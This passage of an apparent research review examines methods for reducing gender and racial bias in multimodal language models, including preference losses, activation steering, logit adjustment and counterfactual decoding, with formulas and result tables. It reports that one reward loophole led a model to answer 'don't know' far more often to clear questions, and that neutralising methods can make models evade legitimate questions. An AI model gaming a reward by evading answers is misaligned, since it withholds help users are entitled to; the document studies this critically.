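But some differences between groups are medically real. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men. If a model's hidden states held no information about gender, it would have to diagnose breast cancer equally often in both. They cite a proof that when a model diagnoses a disease at equal rates in two groups, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have the disease, the two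 error rates must total at least 20 percentage points.

FairLLaVA's penalty tends to have this effect because it measures the link between attribute and hidden state without considering disease. The report-writing loss counteracts the penalty, so the model need not lose all such information. Applying the penalty separately to patients with and without the disease would allow for differences in prevalence, but it could still erase differences in severity. Petersen and colleagues also note that breast tissue can obscure an image, in which case the model should be less confident about that patient.

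Bhosale and colleagues checked whether FairLLaVA's reports preserved how common each disease was. They looked only at findings that their software counted as positive in at least 70% of a group's reports, and most figures changed by less than 6 percentage points. But one of those findings was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which the software counted in an implausible 74% of patients under 45. Radiologists routinely write "no pneumothorax", so the software may have counted reports that mention a condition only to rule it out. The check also leaves out rarer findings, where a lost difference in prevalence would be easy to miss.

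Petersen and colleagues argue that a model may even benefit from encoding demographic information if it learns the relevant physical features instead of relying on broad categories such as race. This could help patients who don't fit the usual categories, including people of mixed race. When a model serves a group badly, they recommend balanced training, collecting more data and checking whether the diagnoses used as labels are biased.

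## Do preference losses reduce bias, and what do they do in image generation?

Preference losses can reduce stereotypes, but there is little evidence that they do so better than ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data. In the most direct test on an image-generation model, ordinary fine-tuning cut gender imbalance by 70%, and adding a preference loss brought the reduction to 72%. DPO, the standard preference loss, is also poorly suited to reducing bias because it trains the model to favor one answer over another, when fairness often requires both to be equally likely.

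### How DPO works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Chen and Li give the form for prompts with an image: each example has a prompt x, an image v, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. As before, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the original. Write g(y) for the change in the log-probability of an answer y since training began:

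$$g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)-\log\pi_{ref}(y\mid x,v)$$

The loss depends on how much more the preferred answer has gained than the rejected one:

$$L_{DPO}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scaling factor. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so g is zero for both answers, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. Then σ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. Driving the two answers further apart always lowers the loss, though the push weakens as the gap grows.

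*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) uses preference pairs designed to make image descriptions fairer. For example, a model describes a person in a photograph as working at a desk in a tidy office. When the prompt adds that the person may have a mental health disorder, the model describes the same person as withdrawn and tense. If a judge model flags the second caption for speculation, stereotyping or pity, the first becomes the preferred answer and the second the rejected one. Panda and colleagues made such pairs from 1,045 photographs and trained InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on them.

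They report that DPO worked better than a prompt asking for a factual, neutral description, and that it eliminated stereotypes and pitying language. But on their main test, the judge had found stereotypes in only three of InternVL3-2B's 1,800 captions (0.17%), and the prompt alone removed those. Unsupported inferences were far more common, at 25% and 31% in the two models, but the prompt had already cut them to 2% and 5%.

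### Rewarding the rarer answer

In each of Panda and colleagues' pairs, one caption is clearly better. But if a picture shows a male and a female doctor and a user asks, "Who is the doctor?", both choices are equally defensible. The model is biased only if it usually chooses the man across many such pictures.

*DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning to even out these choices. For each occupation, it checks whether the model makes the stereotypical or the counter-stereotypical choice more often. The more common choice earns a reward of −1, and any other answer earns +1. If the model picks the man 80% of the time, its average reward is −0.6; at 50% it is zero. If training overshoots and the model starts picking the woman more often, that choice earns −1 instead.

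The researchers trained small adjustments to the models' activations, leaving the weights unchanged, and limited how much the outputs could differ from the original model's. The table shows results with the adjustments at full strength. Bias is the gap between the rates of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical choices, averaged over occupations. Accuracy is measured on pictures in which only one person has the occupation.

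| Model | Bias | Accuracy | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7% → 15.9% | 95.7% → 94.0% | 41.3% → 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8% → 8.7% | 96.5% → 80.0% | 46.0% → 37.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9% → 10.7% | 92.4% → 82.8% | 40.2% → 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5% → 15.0% | 95.4% → 95.4% | 46.7% → 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.2% → 23.4% | 94.8% → 88.0% | 37.0% → 36.6% |

Bias fell in all five models, but only Gemma-3-12B kept both its accuracy and its general ability. The reward has a loophole, because as defined it also gives +1 to an answer that picks neither person. This may explain why Qwen2.5-3B's rate of "don't know" answers to questions with a clear answer rose from 14% to 46% in the text-only version of the experiment.

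### DPO against reinforcement learning in text models

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) compared DPO with two kinds of reinforcement learning. It tested only text models, mainly the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, so its results are only indirect evidence for models that handle images.

DPO learns from answers written in advance. (Reddy and colleagues used a variant called IPO, which limits how far apart the two answers can move.) In PPO, the model writes its own answer, a reward model scores it, and a second network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. GRPO, which *FairReason* used on multimodal models, has no critic. It compares each reward r with the average for its group of answers, here four:

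$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the last one gets a positive A and becomes more likely, even if all four are biased.

GRPO cut average toxicity on open-ended prompts the most, from 0.029 to 0.014, compared with 0.022 for DPO and 0.027 for PPO. It also raised accuracy the most on BBQ questions whose right answer is "can't tell", from 27.5% to 31.2%, compared with 30.0% for PPO and 28.2% for DPO. These questions have three options, so all three models still did worse than random guessing. The reward model was also trained partly on BBQ sentences, which may have helped PPO and GRPO on this test. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, all three methods lowered BBQ accuracy.

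### Models that draw in tokens

Some multimodal language models also produce images. A tokenizer compresses a picture into a sequence of discrete tokens, which the language model handles much as it handles words. The model predicts image tokens one at a time from the prompt, and a decoder turns them into a picture. If nearly all the nurses in its training pictures are women, the model will learn to give high probability to tokens that depict a woman when the prompt asks for a nurse, just as it learns to write "she" when the text is about a nurse.

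In *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) audited six such models: VILA-U, TokenFlow, Emu3, Show-o, Janus and Janus-Pro. They gave each model 50 prompts that named an occupation but no gender or race, generated 160 images per prompt, and used a classifier to label the people in them. Their bias score is the average difference in frequency between each pair of groups, so zero means that all groups appear equally often.

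Gender scores ranged from 0.83 for Emu3 to 0.90 for Janus-Pro, compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion. A score of 0.90 means that, on average, 95% of the images for an occupation show the same gender. The race scores were 0.42 to 0.48, but with four races the maximum is 0.5. If one race dominates and the others share the rest equally, a score of 0.48 means that 97% of the images show the dominant race.

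Some image generators are less skewed. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) found large differences between commercial models, with the best one close to gender parity. However, the study had only about 74 images per model.

### Where the imbalance enters

To find the source of the bias in VILA-U, Liu and colleagues ran a balanced set of face photographs through its image encoder and trained a simple classifier on the resulting vectors. The classifier identified gender accurately, so the encoder preserves the difference between groups. The model also drew the right group when a prompt named one, such as "Asian professor", so the decoder can depict each group.

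Liu and colleagues next compared the image tokens for a neutral prompt, such as "firefighter", with those for "male firefighter" and "female firefighter". The neutral prompt's tokens most resembled those for whichever group the model drew. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the language model.

The imbalance seems to be present before decoding. But the token comparison would give the same result for any model whose decoder draws what the tokens specify, and it can't show whether the language model learned the preference from text or from pictures. A more direct test of the decoder would be to encode and decode a balanced set of photographs and check whether anyone's perceived gender or race changes.

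To compare the models' answers with their drawings, they also gave each model a blank image and asked for the gender of someone in a given occupation, with "unknown" as an option. Most models still favoured one gender. Janus often declined to choose, yet its gender score for drawing was 0.87. This suggests that training a model to refuse such questions doesn't necessarily change what it draws.

Training VILA-U to understand the balanced images also did little to reduce bias in the images it generated, lowering the gender score only from 0.89 to 0.83. This is a weak test of whether reducing bias in image understanding reduces it in generation, because the model learned to identify people's gender and race, not to avoid stereotyping them. However, Lin and colleagues' experiment with CSD, which did target stereotypes, didn't make Janus-Pro's images more balanced either.

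### Equal odds instead of a winner

To reduce bias in the images VILA-U generates, Liu and colleagues used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make pictures for 1,000 occupation prompts. Each of the 10,000 training examples pairs a neutral prompt with six pictures, one each for male, female, White, Black, Asian and Indian.

Training has two stages, both using LoRA at rank 32. The first is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the tokens of these pictures from the neutral prompt. The second adds what the researchers call a balanced preference loss. For a picture y with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p). Write OR for the odds of a picture from one group divided by the odds of a picture from another. The loss is

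$$L_{bal}=\log\left[1+\left(\sigma(\log OR)-\tfrac12\right)^2\right]$$

If a picture of a female nurse has four times the odds of a picture of a male nurse, σ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.086. When the odds are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is zero. With male nurses as the preferred answer, DPO would keep raising their relative odds even after the odds were equal, and could reverse the stereotype.

The balanced loss also leaves out DPO's frozen copy of the original model. This is necessary because if the loss measured each picture's probability relative to that copy, it would be zero before training began and would preserve the original bias.

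Giving two pictures equal probability doesn't guarantee that a model will draw men and women equally often, though. It could give the same probability to one picture of a male nurse and one of a female nurse, yet draw women nine times in ten because it gives a similar probability to nine times as many pictures of women.

The loss also has little effect when the imbalance is worst. A difference of only 0.04 in log-probability per token adds up to about 10 over 256 tokens, which makes one picture about 28,000 times as likely as the other. The logistic function is almost flat there, so the gradient is close to zero. Averaging over tokens instead of summing would avoid this.

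### What the balanced loss adds

The table shows VILA-U's bias scores. Each fine-tuned result comes from the run that targeted the attribute in that column. The last column treats every combination of gender and race as a separate group, and its scores can't exceed 0.25.

| Method | Gender | Race | Gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Prompt asking for diversity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
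| Fine-tuning on reading pictures | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on drawing | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Drawing, then balanced loss | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning on balanced pictures. The balanced loss lowered two scores by 0.02 and raised the race score by 0.03. Sampling error alone makes each gender score uncertain by about 0.01, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so these differences could be due to chance. They didn't test ordinary DPO.

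Reducing bias in one attribute also did little to reduce it in the other. After the balanced loss reduced gender bias to 0.25, the race bias score was 0.50, slightly worse than before training. Even the best combined score, 0.15, is far from balance. At that score, one of the eight groups could appear in 65% of images, compared with an even share of 12.5%.

Liu and colleagues say that their method preserves image quality, but the evidence is mixed. In the run that targeted gender, an automatic quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.77 with or without the balanced loss. The Inception score, which combines quality and variety, rose from 1.87 to 2.10 with the balanced loss and was 1.85 without it. That rise may not be a benefit of the second stage, because fine-tuning on image understanding raised the same score to 2.28 without teaching the model to generate images.

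Plain fine-tuning helped a second model, TokenFlow, less. It lowered the model's gender score from 0.84 to 0.55, and the model's Inception score fell from 2.34 to 1.98.

### Rewarding a set of images

Reinforcement learning could target balance more directly by scoring several images together. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a set of k images for the number of groups that appear in it. If group d has probability q_d, the expected reward is

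$$\sum_d\left[1-(1-q_d)^k\right]$$

For single images this equals 1 whatever the balance of men and women, so training cannot improve it. For two images it is 1.18 if the model draws men 90% of the time, and it reaches its maximum of 1.5 if the model draws men and women equally often.

Onoda and colleagues trained two models that generate images by removing noise. On a fairness scale from 0 to 1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved by 0.22 to 0.36 and FLUX.1-dev by 0.07 to 0.19, depending on which classifier labelled the people. The method needs only finished images and their scores, so it should also work with models that generate images as tokens, but they didn't test this.

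Rewards based on ordinary human preferences can make generated images less demographically balanced. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with images of Black people and adjusted the generator's initial noise to raise their score from one of two popular reward models, HPS or ImageReward. The prompts didn't mention race. Afterwards, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the people as White.

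*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) reports that training on such rewards greatly increased or greatly reduced a video generator's gender bias, depending on the reward model. One remedy is to correct the reward model first. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) trained reward models under constraints such as demographic parity, and the text models that learned from them became less biased without losing quality.

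## Can bias be reduced without changing the model's weights?

Several methods reduce measured bias without changing the model's original weights. The simplest is to add instructions or examples to the prompt, but the effects are small or unpredictable. Methods that edit the model's activations or token scores do better, and two of them have cut stereotyping by 40% or more in some models with little loss of general ability. Others mainly stop a model from mentioning race or gender, which doesn't show that it treats people equally.

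### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest method is to add an instruction to the user's question. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* used three such instructions from earlier work, placed before or after the question. One was a reminder not to judge people by race, gender, age or body type.

In the five-model comparison, the share of traits with a significant gender gap fell only from 86% to 80%, or by three of the 50 combinations tested. The instructions reduced bias on occupations almost as much as LoRA did, but they lowered MMBench scores slightly more.

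A debiasing prompt did no better in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' test of which person a model picks for an occupation. It changed the bias score by at most 1.3 percentage points in four models and raised it from 30.2% to 39.2% in Llama 3.2 11B.

Telling the model the person's gender also backfired. Jung, Chai and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models*, ran a gender classifier on each picture and put its answer in the prompt. The share of descriptions that gave the wrong gender rose from 6.1% to 10.9% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 2.1% to 3.4% in the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They argue that this happened because the prompt could not convey how uncertain the classifier was. The test also counts "person" as correct, and the prompt may have led the models to name a gender instead.

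Asking a model to explain possible biases before it answers has a larger effect but lowers its general performance. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* tested this with synthetic pictures of the same worker as a man and as a woman, and measured bias as the change in the probability of an occupation when the gender changes. The explanation prompt lowered this bias score from 23.2 to 13.6 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 15.7 to 7.4 in Qwen3-VL, but only from 16.2 to 14.2 in InternVL2. It also lowered LLaVA's MMBench score from 62.9 to 48.8 and the other two models' scores by about six points each. Simply asking the model to answer again without bias made LLaVA and InternVL2 more biased. Both prompts lengthen the exchange, so they take more time than a single answer.

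### Examples in the prompt

Many multimodal language models can also learn from examples in the prompt, each a picture paired with the desired answer. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) gave six models two to eight examples and measured how often they named the wrong gender. Its bias score is the error rate for men minus the error rate for women.

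Examples that showed only one gender pushed the models towards that gender. In one test, the model had to choose between "his" and "her" for a person at work. MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was initially 27.5 points higher for women than for men, but after eight examples showing only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. On pictures of two people, Qwen-VL got women's gender wrong 85.5% of the time after eight male examples and 9.7% after eight female ones.

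The effect was much smaller in image captions. Replacing eight female examples with eight male ones changed the error rate for women by at most 1.5 points on the larger caption dataset. The effect was absent when models answered general questions about a picture, probably because those answers rarely contain gendered words.

Balanced examples don't necessarily help either. The gap in Phi-3.5-Vision's captions was 0.09 points without examples, 0.75 with eight balanced examples and 1.01 with eight random ones. Picking the examples most similar to the new picture raised the gap to about 2.3 points, partly because two thirds of the available pictures showed men. Standard scores of caption quality barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the wider gaps.

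Xiang and colleagues found that synthetic pictures weaken the effect. They kept the examples' captions but replaced the photographs with pictures generated from those captions. Across four models and two image generators, this narrowed the gender gap in 24 of 32 comparisons. The largest reduction was 0.9 points, from 2.5 to 1.6, in Phi-3.5-Vision. The average was about 0.14 points, or one or two pictures in a thousand.

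Because these comparisons used only single-gender examples, they show that synthetic pictures can weaken a bias the examples introduce, but not that they can correct a bias the model already had. The generator has to run only once, in advance, but each example picture lengthens the input the model must process.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Steering methods edit a model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. They rely on the observation that a concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in these vectors. In *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) searched LLaVA-1.5 for the direction that leads it to comment on people's race or physical appearance.

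They compared two sets of inputs. One had 1,000 synthetic pictures with a prompt that elicits such comments, and the other had ordinary pictures and prompts whose answers contain none. Write h̄_bias and h̄_std for the average activations on the two sets at one layer. The steering vector is their difference, scaled to length 1:

$$a=\frac{\bar h_{bias}-\bar h_{std}}{\lVert \bar h_{bias}-\bar h_{std}\rVert}$$

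While the model writes its answer, the method removes the part of each activation h that lies along a:

$$h'=h-(a^{\top}h)\,a$$

For example, if a is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), the part of h along a has length 3. Removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to a. Projection does the same to CLIP's text vectors, but here the removal happens at every layer of the language model. This leaves h with no component along a, though the model can still carry information about race along other directions.

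The direction came from synthetic pictures but also worked on real photographs. Mentions of race fell by 65% when measured by counting word pairs and by 57% when measured by GPT-4o. A third estimate, which uses human labels to correct the automatic counts, was 62%, but with a margin of error of 29 percentage points.

A follow-up tested a second model and a way to find the direction without contrasting examples. In Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time via Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering*, the new version starts from the user's own picture and a list of words for the attribute. It runs the model once and records the activations. It then changes the image features v by a single step that makes the listed words likelier:

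$$v'=v+\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_v L)$$

Here L is a loss that rises as the listed words become more likely relative to all other words, and ε is a small step size that depends on the size of the features. The model runs again with v′. The steering vector is the difference between the two runs' activations at a middle layer, scaled to length 1.

Ratzlaff and colleagues gave both models open-ended prompts, such as one asking for five keywords about the person. The table shows how many mentions of each attribute GPT-4o counted per 1,000 responses to synthetic pictures.

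| Model and attribute | Unmodified | Steering with examples | Steering without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, race | 235 | 46 | 257 |
| LLaVA-1.5, age | 771 | 365 | 783 |
| LLaVA-1.5, gender | 1,103 | 842 | 945 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, race | 437 | 194 | 329 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, age | 869 | 893 | 792 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, gender | 1,641 | 1,564 | 1,312 |

Steering with examples cut mentions of race by 80% in LLaVA and 56% in Llama, but it reduced mentions of gender much less. On real photographs from the FACET dataset, Llama's mentions of gender rose from 2,169 to 2,800 by GPT-4o's count, although a count of gendered word pairs in the same test fell from 329 to 120.

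The version without examples hardly helped LLaVA. GPT-4o's counts rose in five of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute, while Llama's fell in eight, mostly by less than a third.

Steering did not seem to affect accuracy. GPT-4o judged that LLaVA's responses matched the synthetic pictures 70.5% of the time before steering and 71.8% afterwards. For real photographs, the figures were 64.5% and 64.3%. Both papers report these four numbers, although they computed the steering direction from different numbers of examples, so the second paper may be repeating the first one's results.

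An answer can also match the picture but omit useful information. Steering LLaVA away from race made it name the person's occupation 30% less often on the synthetic pictures, while steering Llama away from age made it name occupations 42% more often on FACET. The steering directions evidently affect more than the intended attribute.

Steering with examples requires computing the direction only once, then one extra dot product and subtraction per layer for each token. Ratzlaff and colleagues call steering without examples more efficient because it needs no preparation, but it requires computing a gradient through the language model for every picture. Jung and colleagues left steering out of their comparison because they lacked the computing resources for this step.

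### An intervention with adjustable strength

Adding a fixed vector is poorly suited to making a model choose men and women equally often. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this standard technique with a vector pointing from stereotypical to counter-stereotypical answers. The average imbalance within each occupation rose in four of the five models. In Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 26.5% to 30.9%, even though the overall tendency towards stereotypes fell from 18.3% to 8.2%. The vector pushes the answers for every occupation in the same direction, so it can overshoot in occupations that were already close to balance.

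Their own method, direct steering optimisation (DSO), instead learns to even out the choices within each occupation. It changes the output h of each normalisation layer, a layer that rescales activations, as follows:

$$h'=h+\lambda\,(a\odot h+b)$$

The vectors a and b are learned from only 600 examples, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The user sets the strength λ, from 0 for the original model to 1 for the full correction. If an entry of h is 2 and the corresponding entries of a and b are −0.1 and 0.05, full strength changes the entry of h to 1.85, and λ = 0.5 changes it to 1.925.

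At full strength, DSO reduced some models' accuracy considerably. The table shows results for weaker settings, chosen to keep the MMMU score within one standard error of the original. Bias and accuracy were measured as before.

| Model | λ | Bias | Accuracy | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.6 | 32.7% → 22.9% | 95.7% → 95.1% | 41.3% → 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2 | 25.8% → 15.4% | 96.5% → 95.7% | 46.0% → 44.9% |
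| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 | 26.9% → 23.5% | 92.4% → 90.5% | 40.2% → 41.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.8 | 26.5% → 19.3% | 95.4% → 95.9% | 46.7% → 48.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.4 | 30.2% → 24.6% | 94.8% → 94.2% | 37.0% → 40.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows why adjustable strength is useful. At λ = 0.2, it kept 61% of the full reduction in bias and lost less than one point of accuracy, compared with 16.5 points at full strength. Gemma-3-4B benefited much less, because its bias fell by only an eighth at the weaker setting. The MMMU scores stayed stable partly because of how λ was chosen, so they are weak evidence of how the models would perform on other tests.

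DSO also has a theoretical guarantee. Training limits the KL divergence between the outputs of the steered and original models to some value δ. If that limit holds on a test, the average score can change by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$$

where σ is no more than 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1. A divergence of 0.02 would therefore allow a change of up to 10 percentage points. The guarantee is loose, and it applies only where the divergence really does stay below δ. Training on pictures of people at work doesn't ensure that for exam questions.

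DSO adds one multiplication and one addition per activation and changes the equivalent of less than 0.005% of the model's parameters. At a fixed λ, it has the same effect as adjusting the scale and offset of each normalisation layer. In that sense it is a very small form of fine-tuning, except that the user can change its strength for each request.

### Giving the image more weight

Some gender errors occur because a model's language habits outweigh what the picture shows. A model that associates guards with men may call a female guard "he". Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, try to correct this by changing attention, the operation through which each token draws information from others:

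$$\text{Attention}=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

Q and K determine how strongly each token attends to every other one, V holds the information that passes between them, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. An entry of −∞ in the mask M blocks a connection, and an entry of 0 leaves it open. ViD favours connections that carry information from the picture to text tokens. Separate settings control its strength in the early, middle and late layers, and the late layers matter most.

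The main test checks whether a model names the right gender. LLaVA's score rose from 0.93 to 0.99 on FACET and from 0.67 to nearly 1 on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. InstructBLIP also improved on both. The third model, Shikra, fell from 0.92 to 0.89 on FACET.

The scores are hard to interpret because the formula gives 1 to a wrong gender, so lower should be better, but the main table treats higher as better. In another table, where lower is better, ViD reduced bias in LLaVA by 15% for occupation, by 12% for occupation and skin tone, and by 10% when hair was added. The accompanying text gives an average reduction of 18.3%, which can't be the average of those three figures.

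ViD added less than 1% to the time per answer. It also had little effect on scores on POPE, a hallucination test in which models say whether a given object is in a picture. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points for LLaVA and fell by 0.8 for InstructBLIP and 1.9 for Shikra.

Cheng and colleagues tried a training-free method for reducing hallucination as a baseline for social debiasing. They call it POPE, which is normally the name of a hallucination test. On the CMSC dataset, the method worsened MinSkew in all four models.

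### Adjusting the token scores

Other methods act at the last step, when the model has given every possible next token a score. Jung and colleagues call theirs adaptive logit adjustment (ALA); a logit is a token's score before conversion into a probability. ALA uses two small classifiers. One estimates the person's gender from the picture and gives a number s between −1 and 1. The other reads the text written so far, including the token that the model is about to add, and gives a number α on the same scale. ALA then changes each token's score z_i:

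$$z_i'=z_i-\lambda(\alpha-s)\beta_i$$

The value β_i, computed in advance, measures how strongly token i indicates one gender. Suppose positive numbers mean male, and the picture shows a woman (s = −0.8), but the model is about to write "he" (α = 0.9). With λ = 2 and β values of 0.8 for "he" and −0.8 for "she", the score of "he" falls by 2.72 and that of "she" rises by the same amount. If "he" was ten times as likely as "she" before this adjustment, "she" is now about 23 times as likely as "he".

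This version aligns the text with the picture. A neutralising version sets s to zero and uses the absolute values of α and β, so it lowers the scores of both "he" and "she" and favours words such as "person". In both versions, ALA intervenes only when the absolute value of β for the chosen token is at least 0.1.

The models described 15,623 FACET photographs of one person each. The fairness score combines the overall rate e of wrong genders with the difference between the rates for women and men:

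$$\sqrt{e^2+(e_F-e_M)^2}$$

A description that names no gender counts as correct, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Unmodified | Aligning | Neutralising |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| PaliGemma | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.03 |

The aligning version's gains are within the margin of error. The neutralising version did better, most clearly in PaliGemma and Qwen, though a model can get a perfect score on this measure by never mentioning gender.

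A second test measures something closer to stereotyping. The models gave five keywords to describe people like the one in the picture, and a classifier rated how toxic the words were. This time ALA steered the text away from toxic words instead of gendered ones. In PaliGemma, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups fell from 6.1 to 4.5 with the aligning version and 3.8 with the neutralising one. LLaVA's gap was already small, and fell from 0.70 to 0.65 and 0.60 respectively.

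ALA increased the time per answer by 1.2% and GPU memory by 3.1%, but it depends on the accuracy of its classifiers. The image classifier for LLaVA was correct about 96% of the time on a collection of face photographs. Most of its errors were low-confidence predictions, for which ALA makes only small changes.

### Combining predictions for several groups

Counterfactual ensemble decoding (CED) asks what the model would have written if the person had belonged to another group, and combines the answers. It doesn't edit the picture. Instead, Xiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 1,000 photographs per group to find a direction d in the image features that separates, for example, women from men. They then move the features h away from the person's own group:

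$$\hat h=h-\alpha\,P(h)\,\sigma\,d$$

P(h) is the classifier's estimate of the person's group, σ is the typical spread of the features at that layer, and α sets the step size. With four racial groups, CED makes three such counterfactual versions.

The language model processes both the original and the counterfactual features. At each token, CED finds the middle or late layer where the predictions from the two sets of features differ most, and combines the scores from that layer. Suppose the original features give "nurse" a probability of 0.8 and "doctor" 0.2, and the counterfactual features give the reverse. Averaging the scores makes the two words equally likely. To prevent implausible words, CED also rules out any token whose probability under the original features at that layer is less than a tenth of the highest.

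CED uses a weighted average that is close to a plain average. Each token's weight depends on an uncertainty term, −p log p, where p is the token's probability. With the natural logarithm, this term lies between 0 and 0.37, so for two groups and the researchers' settings, the weights stay between 0.41 and 0.59.

The table shows results for the ten most biased pairs of occupations in the test with male and female versions of each worker. Accuracy is the share of correct occupations, and all figures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

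| Model | Gender bias | Accuracy | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 → 7.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 | 62.9 → 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 → 4.1 | 77.7 → 76.0 | 83.9 → 81.7 |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 → 9.1 | 76.1 → 78.8 | 82.6 → 82.4 |

CED reduced this bias by 61% on average, while projecting gender out of the image features lowered the score by less than one point in each model. CED also reduced racial bias by 48% on average when models had to pick the face that matched an occupation, a trait or another description. In free descriptions of people at work, the difference in stereotyped words between men and women fell by 38%.

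These are among the best results for any method that doesn't change the weights, but the researchers tuned the step size α for each model and dataset on a tenth of the test data. A developer without such a sample might choose a worse value.

Equal shares can also be the wrong goal. When asked to pick the face of a terrorist, LLaVA chose a Black person 39% of the time and a White person 12% of the time. CED changed these figures to 29% and 25%, but the model still picked a terrorist by looking at faces.

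CED also needs much more computation than ALA or DSO, because the language model must process two versions of the input for gender and four for race. In Jung and colleagues' tests, another decoding method that runs the model twice took 101.5% longer per answer. Processing the versions in parallel could save time but would use more memory.

### Not mentioning an attribute and not being influenced by it

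A model can write "This person is a nurse" for a woman and "This person is a doctor" for a man in the same clothes. Neither sentence mentions gender, so counting mentions of gender would miss this bias. It would also count "a woman repairing an engine", which mentions gender without stereotyping anyone.

Steering experiments by Ratzlaff and colleagues show that mentions of race and the gap in negative descriptions between racial groups can change independently. In Llama, steering without examples cut mentions of race by a quarter, but the gap between the groups with the most and the fewest negative descriptions rose from 41 to 49 per 1,000 responses. In LLaVA, the same method slightly increased mentions of race, yet the gap fell from 20 to 11.

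Tests that accept or ignore neutral wording have a similar weakness. When Zhao and colleagues restricted attention to connections within the picture, LLaVA's fairness score was almost perfect, at 0.9995, but the score counted only the 9% of answers that named a gender. They report how often each model named a gender and acknowledge that no good metric yet penalises both bias and evasion. Xiang and colleagues dealt with the problem by repeating their comparison on only the captions that named a gender.

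Counterfactual pictures, which differ only in the person's group, test more directly whether the group influences the answer. CED's gender results come from such a test. DSO's score also measures the model's choices rather than its words. Even so, equal scores on one set of questions don't mean the information about the group is gone. DebiasLens, for instance, lowered bias scores, but gender was still easy to detect in the image features.

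### When the user asks about the attribute

Sometimes the user needs to know a person's gender, as when a blind person asks who is in a photograph. Jung and colleagues tested this by asking models for the gender of the person in each picture, with "male" and "female" as the only options. The aligning version of ALA left LLaVA's overall accuracy at 87.0% and PaliGemma's at 85.3%. Two older methods that remove gender from the model's internal vectors did worse for women. One lowered LLaVA's accuracy for women by 2.2 points, and the other lowered PaliGemma's by 2.6.

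The neutralising version had the better fairness scores, but the detailed results don't include it. This version lowers the scores of both "male" and "female", so it could make a model avoid the question.

CED has a similar problem in principle. If the original features lead to "woman" and the counterfactual ones to "man", averaging them should make the two answers about equally likely. In practice, the counterfactual seems incomplete. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, CED changed LLaVA's description of a female chief executive from "attractive" to "professional", but the model still described her as a woman.

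All of these methods can be switched off for a single request, and DSO can also be made weaker. Deciding when to do this is harder. A question about someone's gender is easy to recognise, but "Describe this picture" could come from a blind user who wants to know that the person is a woman or from a recruiter who shouldn't be told.

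## Does the reduction hold outside the test it was trained on?

The reduction only partly holds outside the test it was trained on. Fine-tuning on one set of labels often does little to reduce bias on other labels, and it sometimes makes a model less fair on them. Gains on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text. Several of the tests also have flaws that make it hard to tell how much bias has been removed.

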